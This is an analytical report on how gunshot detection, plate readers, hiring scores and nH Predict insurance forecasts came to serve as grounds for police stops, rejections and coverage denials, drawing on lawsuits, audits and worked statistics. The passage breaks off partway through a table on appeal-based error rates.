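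One of these stops began with a car parked more than twelve inches from the kerb. The officer patted down a passenger, citing the "known violent area" and the man's trembling hands, and found no weapon. In another, a man swore at passing officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts nearby, but it wasn't. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, that of a man who ran and threw a loaded gun onto a roof.

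American law gives police a reason to cite past gunshot alerts when justifying a stop. A brief stop requires *reasonable suspicion*, which is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough by itself, though officers may consider it alongside other facts. A count of alerts looks like objective evidence that an area is high-crime. But it includes every false alarm, and it can be high only where the city has installed sensors, which in Chicago meant 12 police districts. The company built the system to detect shots fired within the past minute, and a count of old alerts doesn't indicate whether the person being stopped has a gun.

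This change needed no new software and, as far as the inspectors' account shows, no new policy. The number of alerts that lead to stops doesn't reflect it, because these officers weren't responding to an alert.

Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, found that the system did not add to existing racial disparities in Chicago's stops and arrests, according to City Journal. This is evidence against one common criticism, but it doesn't mean that officers had better grounds for individual stops.

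### What the accuracy figure counts as an error

The 9.1% figure doesn't prove that nine alerts in ten are false, though critics often treat it as if it does. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* is right to object on this point. Police may find no evidence of a real shot because the shooter picked up the casings, witnesses left, or officers arrived late or searched briefly.

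SoundThinking's own figures for ShotSpotter are 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate, but they depend on customers reporting mistakes. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, explains that the company takes clients' reports of possible errors, decides whether an error occurred, and keeps the tally that Edgeworth audited. If officers find nothing and leave without complaining, the alert counts as correct. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) criticised the company for this and for not publishing error rates measured under realistic conditions.

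New York's records give some idea of how much depends on the unexplained alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined 940 alerts from June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were real gunfire, was 13% if every unconfirmed alert was false and 95% if every one was real. Officers' records can't show where in that range the true figure lies. Even under the favourable assumption, 5% of alerts were false, ten times the company's rate. However, the data cover only one month in one city, and officers can wrongly dismiss a real shot.

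The contract's performance target doesn't count false alarms as errors. Its formula divides the number of alerts by the sum of alerts, shootings that the sensors missed, and shootings that the system or its reviewers wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in January 2022, there were 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and 2 wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 102 ÷ 122, or 84%, below the 90% target. If fireworks had set off another 100 alerts, the score would have risen to 202 ÷ 222, or 91%, and the company would have met the target.

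SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and leaves out whether police learn of gunfire quickly and save lives. The police department added that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but the department doesn't collect the data to show how many.

A precise test would involve firing real guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, then counting missed gunshots and false alarms. After turning ShotSpotter off in September 2024, Chicago invited proposals for a system with 95% accuracy, and it has since been revising its plan for a trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The city may have to decide what it wants to measure, because the 95% requirement is hard to interpret without knowing whether false alarms count as errors.

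### Do the alerts save lives?

Police seem to arrive sooner when sensors alert them to gunfire. In the New York audit, officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor shootings reported to 911. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that median response time fell by 1.2 minutes during a year-long pilot in North Carolina. Alerts also reach police when nobody calls. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call.

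Piza's research on gunshot sensors in Chicago and Kansas City, summarised by the National Institute of Justice, found that police responded faster but did not solve a larger share of cases, and that the number of people shot did not fall. Piza wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the evidence supported Chicago's decision to cancel ShotSpotter. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) found that about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day in Chicago drew officers away from confirmed emergencies and delayed help to other callers.

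The strongest recent case for ShotSpotter is that it may help save people who have been shot. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, reported on a working paper that compared victims on either side of the borders between Chicago police districts with and without sensors. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that could amount to 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could still be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that settling the question by standard methods would take about 87 years of Chicago's shooting data. They estimated a 70% to 99.6% probability that the benefits exceeded the costs, and reached the higher figure by assuming that ShotSpotter didn't cause more shootings.

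Chicago officers carry tourniquets and know how to use them, so the estimate is plausible. It is a reason to send officers quickly to a possible shooting, but it has no bearing on whether they should search a passer-by. A city could keep using gunshot alerts to dispatch officers while forbidding their use to justify searches.

### An alert as evidence of murder

On May 31, 2020, Michael Williams was giving his 25-year-old neighbour Safarian Herring a lift in Chicago when Herring was fatally shot. Williams said the bullet came through an open window. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* recounts that police used a ShotSpotter alert to conclude that Williams had fired it inside the car. He spent nearly a year in jail.

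Nobody disputed that there had been a gunshot, but the case depended on whether the gun was inside or outside the car. ShotSpotter had warned the police in its contract that the system couldn't generally be relied on for shots inside vehicles. In July 2021 prosecutors told the judge that they had too little evidence, and the judge dismissed the charges. In March 2026 the city agreed to pay Williams $500,000, without any finding that it was liable.

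SoundThinking (2026) rejects the blame, saying that ShotSpotter identifies gunfire, not individuals. It points out that police arrested Williams three months after the alert, following an investigation, and that the arrest report didn't mention ShotSpotter. The company also says it contacted prosecutors itself to warn them that the acoustic evidence didn't support their theory, and it believes this led to his release.

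That describes the original scope fairly, but the company has helped extend the tool's use beyond dispatch. SoundThinking sells forensic analysis and expert testimony, and advertises that courts have admitted its evidence in more than 400 cases. Police have also used the sensors' recordings of human voices in court. *Gunshot Detection*, from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes this as a change from the purpose for which cities installed the sensors.

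### From a wanted list to a pattern of movement

A number-plate reader photographs a passing vehicle and converts its plate into text. Traditionally, software compares that text with a *hot list* of plates wanted by police, such as those of stolen cars, and alerts officers to a match. Tests of the reader measure whether it reads plates correctly, but a justified stop also requires that the list be accurate and up to date, and that the entry give police a reason to detain whoever is driving.

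Suppose a million vehicles pass a camera and 500 of their plates are on the list. If the reader misreads 1% of plates, and one misreading in a thousand matches a listed plate, it produces about ten false alerts among some 500. Suppose also that 5% of the 500 listed plates belong to stolen cars that police have already returned to their owners. That adds about 25 mistaken alerts, which would occur even if the reader never misread a plate.

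A misread number plate is easy to catch if someone checks it. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen plate that belonged on a truck. The officers in that car couldn't read the plate in the dark photograph, but they radioed the match to a colleague, who stopped Green without comparing the numbers himself. Police held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her and searched her car. A trial judge ruled for the city, but in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) a federal appeals court revived her lawsuit, leaving a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful when nobody had verified the match. The city later settled for $495,000.

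Flock Safety, which sells plate readers to police forces across the United States, now does more than match plates. Its cameras feed a national database in which police can look up where a vehicle has been. The ACLU's Jay Stanley reported in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (July 2025) that the company was beginning to offer tools that analyse drivers' movements and point police to those that look suspicious. *Flock expands pre-crime policing from air travel to road travel* (2025), from the civil-liberties site Papers, Please!, points out that the new tools search everyone's records to produce a reason for police interest, whereas an officer who looks up a plate already has one.

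Flock's plate reading and national search are established products, and by August 2026 some police forces were testing its next, wider platform. According to S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group responding to reporting by WIRED, the platform flags drivers' associates, tracks movement patterns and brings in police case files and commercial identity records.

Reading a plate accurately does almost nothing to show that a vehicle flagged for its travel pattern is involved in a crime. Suppose 100 of the million vehicles in the earlier example are carrying drugs, and a rule based on travel patterns catches 80 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. The rule flags about 10,080 vehicles, and more than 99% of those are not carrying drugs, even if the cameras read every plate perfectly. A real rule might do better or worse. Finding out would require checking how many flagged vehicles, and how many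 in a comparison group of unflagged ones, were involved in a crime.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, leaves customers to decide how they use its tools. Asked about immigration enforcement, he said in a podcast quoted by Democracy Now! in July 2026 that "the company has no opinion on this". A police force that adopts pattern flags would therefore have to decide for itself what a flag justifies. These flags are also harder to check than hot-list matches. An officer could have cleared Denise Green by reading her number plate, but a driver whose weekly trips resemble a smuggler's can't show so quickly that the flag is wrong.

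## How did tools that describe job applicants come to rank and reject them?

Employers bought much of their early hiring software to save time on routine work, such as recording an interview for a manager to watch later or copying the facts in a CV into a database. Developers then added scores to both kinds of product. Employers can use these scores to reject applicants without anyone watching their interviews or reading their CVs, and those applicants may never learn that software was involved.

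### From recording interviews to scoring them

HireVue, founded in Utah in 2004, began by recording job interviews. Candidates answered set questions on camera when it suited them, and recruiters watched the recordings when they had time. Automatic transcription later turned the speech into text that recruiters can search and computers can measure.

In the 2010s HireVue added assessments that scored the interviews. To build one, its staff could train a model on the recorded answers and performance ratings of a client's existing employees, to find features that distinguished strong performers from weak ones. The model then scored new candidates on the same features, which came from their words, voices and faces. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that facial movements could make up 29% of a score.

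In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020. It said it had done so because software had become much better at analysing language and its own research showed that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired that the feature "wasn't worth the concern". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

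So the company presented the change as a judgement that the drawbacks of facial analysis outweighed its benefits, without conceding that the facial scores had been wrong. The 29% figure and the claim of little added value can both be true, because facial movements may have carried much the same information as the words. Even so, a candidate's face could have lowered their score. HireVue kept scoring what people said after it dropped the camera data, so the product did not go back to only recording interviews.

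Scoring also makes transcription errors more serious. A recruiter who finds a garbled sentence can replay the video, but a model that scores only the transcript can't. In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a HireVue interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers, and said that the feedback she received had advised her to "practice active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in that interview. Candidates can't easily tell whether a recorded interview has been scored.

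### How a CV becomes a match score

CV software followed a similar path. Products differ and vendors keep the details secret, but a match score typically takes five steps.

1. **Extract.** The software finds job titles, employers, dates, qualifications and skills in the CV.
2. **Standardise.** It maps different wordings to a common label, so that "software dev" and "programmer" count as the same occupation.
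3. **Compare.** It does the same to the job advertisement and measures the overlap. Many systems also convert both texts into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and calculate how close together they are.
4. **Predict.** A model combines these measurements into a single number, with weights that it learned from past cases.
5. **Sort.** The recruiter's screen lists applicants from the highest number to the lowest.

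An extraction test can show that the software read 98% of job titles correctly, but it doesn't measure whether people with those titles do the job well, which a prediction of success requires. The weights also depend on what the developer counted as success in the past cases. If the model learned from records of whom recruiters invited to interview, it estimates whom recruiters would invite, including applicants they would favour for bad reasons.

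The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) allege that Eightfold scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", using a model that draws on more than 1.5 billion data points. According to the complaint, employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before a human sees their applications. The platform also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the case, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The complaint cites reports that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out people it classifies as unqualified, and that 38% use it to match and rank applicants.

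### The applicant ranked 51st

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software sorts them by match score, and the recruiter opens the top 50 applications. The person ranked 51st gets the same result as the person ranked 1,000th. Nobody reads either CV, and some weeks later both applicants get an automatic rejection email, although the software only ranked them and the recruiter never judged them unsuitable.

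The gap between 50th and 51st place can be tiny. If scores run from 0 to 100 and follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the top 50 starts at about 76.4. Near that score there are roughly ten applicants per point, so neighbours are about a tenth of a point apart. Another 39 people are less than three points below the cut-off. If rewording a CV can move its score by three points, wording alone could decide whether any of them gets read.

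How many good candidates the recruiter misses depends on how well the score predicts performance. Suppose its *correlation* with later performance is 0.3, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. On average, about seven of the 50 people who would do the job best are in the top 50 by score. Picking 50 CVs at random would find two or three of them, so the score helps a recruiter who can't read 1,000 applications, but a recruiter who reads only the top 50 still misses about 43 of the best 50. Even at a correlation of 0.5, which would be very good for a hiring test, the recruiter finds only about 12.

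An applicant's chances also depend on how many other people apply. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 CVs will miss the one ranked 51st, but would have read it, with the same score, if only 50 people had applied. If the employer instead sets the software to reject everyone who scores below 70, the result no longer depends on who else applied, but somebody has to justify the number 70. An auditor can find that cut-off in the software's settings, whereas a recruiter who stops scrolling after 50 names may leave no record of a rule.

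Stricter selection also magnifies differences between groups. Suppose half the applicants are women and their scores average two points lower than men's. If the employer interviews the top 500, it will see about 270 men and 230 women, so women's selection rate is 85% of men's. If it interviews only the top 50, it will see about 30 men and 20 women, and the ratio falls to about 66%. A gap of ten people could be chance in one hiring round, but probably not if it recurs over many rounds.

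### What American testing rules require

That ratio has a legal meaning in the United States. In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*. With the same software and scores, the employer in the example would pass this test if it interviewed 500 people but fail it if it interviewed 50.

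If a procedure has an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group, the Guidelines treat its use as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. To *validate* a procedure is to show with evidence that it measures or predicts something that matters in the job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence, which the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

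- *Criterion-related validity*: data showing that scores predict, or go along with, important parts of people's work.
- *Content validity*: data showing that the test is a fair sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct validity*: data showing that the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that has been shown to matter for success in the job.

A match score sold as a "likelihood of success" most naturally calls for the first kind. An employer would compare the scores of people it hired with how well they later did the job. Ideally, it would hire some low scorers too, since otherwise it can't learn how the people it rejected would have done.

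Under the Guidelines, an employer also needs evidence to support the way it uses a score. Evidence that supports pass-or-fail screening may not be enough to support ranking, and if the employer's chosen method has a greater adverse impact than another, the employer has to justify that method. This is close to a rule against scope drift, because an employer that validated a score for screening out plainly unqualified people could not assume that the same study justified reading only the top 50 applications.

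The Guidelines define a selection procedure as any measure used as a basis for an employment decision, including casual interviews and unscored application forms, so it makes little difference if a tool is sold as a description. A CV parser that only fills in a database might fall outside that definition, but it almost certainly falls within it once a recruiter uses its output to choose which applications to open. The duty falls mainly on the employer, which may use a vendor's validity study under certain conditions but can't rely on the vendor's reputation or promotional literature. The Guidelines don't cover discrimination by age or disability, so they don't apply to some of the most important claims now before the courts.

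The Guidelines may not last much longer either. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the federal government, concluded that they were "still in effect today" but unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that the Guidelines require too much paperwork, with 34 "essential" items for criterion-related validity alone. In its view, tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

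The opinion does not bind courts or private employers. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for *disparate impact*, the legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more. But federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in a rule that took effect on July 31, but still requires federal selection methods to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review. The law firm Seyfarth advises that the existing requirements remain in effect until the EEOC finishes this process.

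The Office of Legal Counsel's concern about the burden is reasonable, especially for small employers. But its standard would let a company defend a match score by showing that it seems relevant, without checking whether high scorers do the job better than low scorers. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the clearest federal statement that evidence for one use of a test doesn't automatically support another.

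### Mobley v. Workday

Workday makes personnel software that many large employers use to receive and process job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, he submitted one application shortly before 1 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

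Workday says that its software doesn't make hiring decisions and that its customers stay in control of them. It says its matching feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement. Customers may have formal control, but that doesn't show how much recruiters use their own judgement. In experiments, recruiters have followed biased recommendations.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she ruled that Workday could be liable as an *agent* of the employers, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She explained that a company that sells a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older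 people, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Her distinction is very close to the one between a perception tool and a decision recommender.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday argued that employers used its features in too many different ways for one case to cover them, but the judge found that the alleged use of its AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants gave their claims enough in common. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the case. That figure includes all rejections and doesn't show how many the AI influenced.

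In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The company had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

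In each of these rulings, the judge decided whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, not whether the software discriminates. The Justice Department expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so the opinion doesn't directly threaten the age claim. On October 1, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of when AI vendors can face discrimination claims.

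### Is a match score a credit report?

The suit against Eightfold concerns consumer reporting rather than discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who both have backgrounds in science or technology, applied for jobs through the platform in 2025 and never got an interview. They sued in a California state court on January 20, 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. They claim that Eightfold produces *consumer reports* without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants.

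The legal definition of a consumer report includes information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that is "used or expected to be used" as a factor in deciding eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, for a fee, is a consumer reporting agency. It has to check what its customers want the reports for, and the people it reports on have a right to see and dispute the contents. If the plaintiffs are right, a vendor can't escape these duties by saying that its score only describes applicants, because the expected use is part of the definition.

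The case also depends on where the information comes from. The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and it quotes company material about analysing data from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). It has said that its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

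Even that account may not settle the matter. The plaintiffs cite a 2024 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a vendor could count as a reporting agency if it drew on data from other employers among its customers. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the statute itself. It is also unclear whether a comparison between a CV and a job advertisement is information about somebody's character. A prediction of success, or a label such as "introvert", fits the definition much more easily.

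Mills also listed this suit as still testing its legal theory in October 2026. A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants a way to find and correct errors, which someone ranked 51st currently lacks. It would not require the score to predict job performance, and a report can be open to inspection and free of factual mistakes without helping an employer tell who will do the job well.

### When AI screening improves hiring

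Human screening is easy to improve on in many companies. Recruiters skim CVs in seconds, ask different candidates different questions and get tired. Structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same job-related questions and is marked on the same scale, have long predicted performance better than informal conversations, and software is good at that kind of consistency.

The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested AI job interviews in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). About 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% higher retention after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked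 the AI.

This is strong evidence because the study was large, used random assignment, and measured outcomes after the interview. The voice agent asked the questions and people judged the answers, so the study supports using AI to gather information but does not directly support letting the agent reject anyone.

In *Better Together* (2025), Ada Aka, Emil Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job either to ordinary CV screening or to a process that began with an AI-led structured video interview. Candidates who got through either process had the same final interview, with human interviewers who didn't know how they had been screened. About 53% of the candidates from the AI route passed, compared with 29% from the CV route. At those rates, an employer would need about 19 final interviews to find ten people who pass using the AI route, and about 35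 using CV screening.

In this experiment the AI interview did help decide who advanced, so the result favours a tool that recommends decisions over a common alternative. However, passing an interview is not the same as doing the job well. One of the co-authors also runs micro1, the company whose AI interviewer was tested. The AI route tended to select younger applicants with less experience. Better results for the employer can therefore come with the kind of age difference that Mobley alleges, and an employer that measures only how many finalists pass would not notice it.

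## How did forecasts and images become grounds for insurance decisions?

Like large employers, insurers handle more cases than their staff can study closely and have bought software that describes each one. One program forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and others grade the condition of roofs from aerial photographs. In both areas, customers who lost cover have blamed the software's output. The health insurer in the main lawsuit denies that the forecast determined its decisions.

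### What nH Predict estimates

The forecasting program, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care for insurers after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, began using naviHealth's services in July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020. The patients are in *Medicare Advantage* plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. After a bad fall, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat them daily.

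Former patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its outputs, including an estimated length of stay, the physical function a patient may regain, the help they may need at home, the risk of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went next.

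nH Predict's outputs are all estimates, so it is nominally a perception tool. Its predicted length of stay describes what usually happens to similar patients. The prediction probably reflects past payment decisions as well as medical need, since earlier patients often left when their coverage ended. It doesn't show whether a particular patient can safely go home on a particular day.

The two sides disagree about the program's original purpose. UnitedHealth calls it a "care support tool" that helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The plaintiffs, relying on reporting by the health news site STAT, allege that its creator meant it to save insurers money. If they are right, its use to shorten stays was intended from the start and was not "scope drift."

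### How an estimate could become an end date

UnitedHealth says a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who, unlike the coordinator, can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

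The plaintiffs allege that the coordinators had much less freedom than this. They say UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of nH Predict's projections, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, the coordinator would have to offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one. This allegation also comes from STAT's November 2023 report, which was based on staff accounts, and UnitedHealth denies it.

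The clearest reported example involves Security Health Plan, another insurer that used naviHealth. In March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would need 16.6 days of care. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of further treatment.

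Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case against UnitedHealth, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he could not start physical therapy until after a doctor removed his splint in late June. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, saying that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". It rejected his appeal because he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. His therapist noted weakness and reduced movement.

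The other plaintiffs lost coverage after stays of about 8 to 19 days, apart from one who alleges that UnitedHealth refused him any care after he left the hospital. The length of a stay doesn't show by itself whether a forecast set the end date. Comparing each stay with the patient's nH Predict estimate would help, but the two could also match because the forecast was accurate and the patient was ready to leave. The most informative cases would be those like Walter's, in which payment stopped on the predicted day although the notes showed that the patient still needed care.

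A sample nH Predict report included in the complaint suggests that the forecasts had some role in payment. The report uses scores for mobility, activity and cognition to produce an expected length of stay. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit accuses insurance company of using faulty AI* (2023), the report ends with a statement that the patient's health plan received it "for consideration in authorizing care and treatment". An insurer can consider a forecast without following it, but this wording would be odd for a tool meant only for planning a patient's return home.

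Even the use that UnitedHealth admits can affect who keeps their cover, because payment can stop at any review. Suppose reviewers wrongly end cover 5% of the time when a patient still needs care. A patient who needs care throughout four reviews would then have about a 19% chance of wrongly losing cover. Medicare requires periodic assessments, so some reviews are unavoidable. But a short forecast that leads to earlier or more frequent reviews would raise the risk even if no physician saw the forecast. An accurate forecast also makes a poor cut-off, since about half of similar patients will need longer than the typical stay.

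### What the court has decided so far

No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. The plaintiffs filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and those two claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

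The lawsuit is therefore about whether physicians decided each case or forecasts replaced their judgement. Either side could win on that question, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much more of its internal material. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it "to supplant physician decision-making". UnitedHealth must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board did about the program. Some of the material goes back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after UnitedHealth started using nH Predict.

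Elkins did not make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may learn a lot about how employees used the forecasts, but they will find it hard to test the forecasts' accuracy. Elkins did not decide whether the tool determines coverage, leaving that question for a later stage.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the *filed rate doctrine*, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). Elkins agreed on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). On September 4, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the allegations about error rates, targets and discipline. It also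 pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action, so the plaintiffs can't yet represent other patients. The latest filing Georgetown Law lists for the case is a scheduling order of September 18.

### What the Senate investigation found

In October 2024 the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*. The report examines *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before care begins, at UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS. Together the three companies cover 60% of people in Medicare Advantage plans, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers.

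According to the American Hospital Association's (2024) summary of the findings, all three insurers refused requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than other requests. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate figures cited in the *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). Axios (2024) reported that the rate rose every year while the company was introducing automated processes. The Senate staff described a December 2022 meeting where a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

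The plaintiffs treat the rise as evidence about nH Predict, but their lawsuit centres on cutting off coverage after admission, which the figures don't measure. If UnitedHealthcare approved a patient's stay in a nursing facility and stopped paying two weeks later, the case would count as an approval. UnitedHealth's statement that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any aspect of prior authorisation "since May 2023" implies that they did before. The company maintains that medical directors never relied on the program to refuse a request.

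Other things also changed in those years. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare handed the management of this care to naviHealth, which brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and from 2020 the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes. Comparing types of facility could help separate these causes. NaviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, so a similar rise in refusals there would suggest that something other than the forecast was responsible. But Elkins ruled that documents about those facilities were irrelevant because naviHealth doesn't use the program for them, and that ruling makes the comparison harder for the plaintiffs.

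### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) notes that the claim was circulating again as breaking news in September 2026, nearly three years after the lawsuit began. The plaintiffs base the error rate on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal administrative judges. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

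Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 10 patients appeal, and 9 of them win. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the insurer was wrong in those 9 cases, but nobody has checked the 990 denials that weren't appealed. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.9%, if those 990 were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all wrong.

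If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the error rate lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The range is wide when few people appeal. The complaint puts the appeal rate at about 0.2%, but that number comes from a study by KFF, a health research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. KFF's separate figures for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage show that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals.

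| Figures used | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
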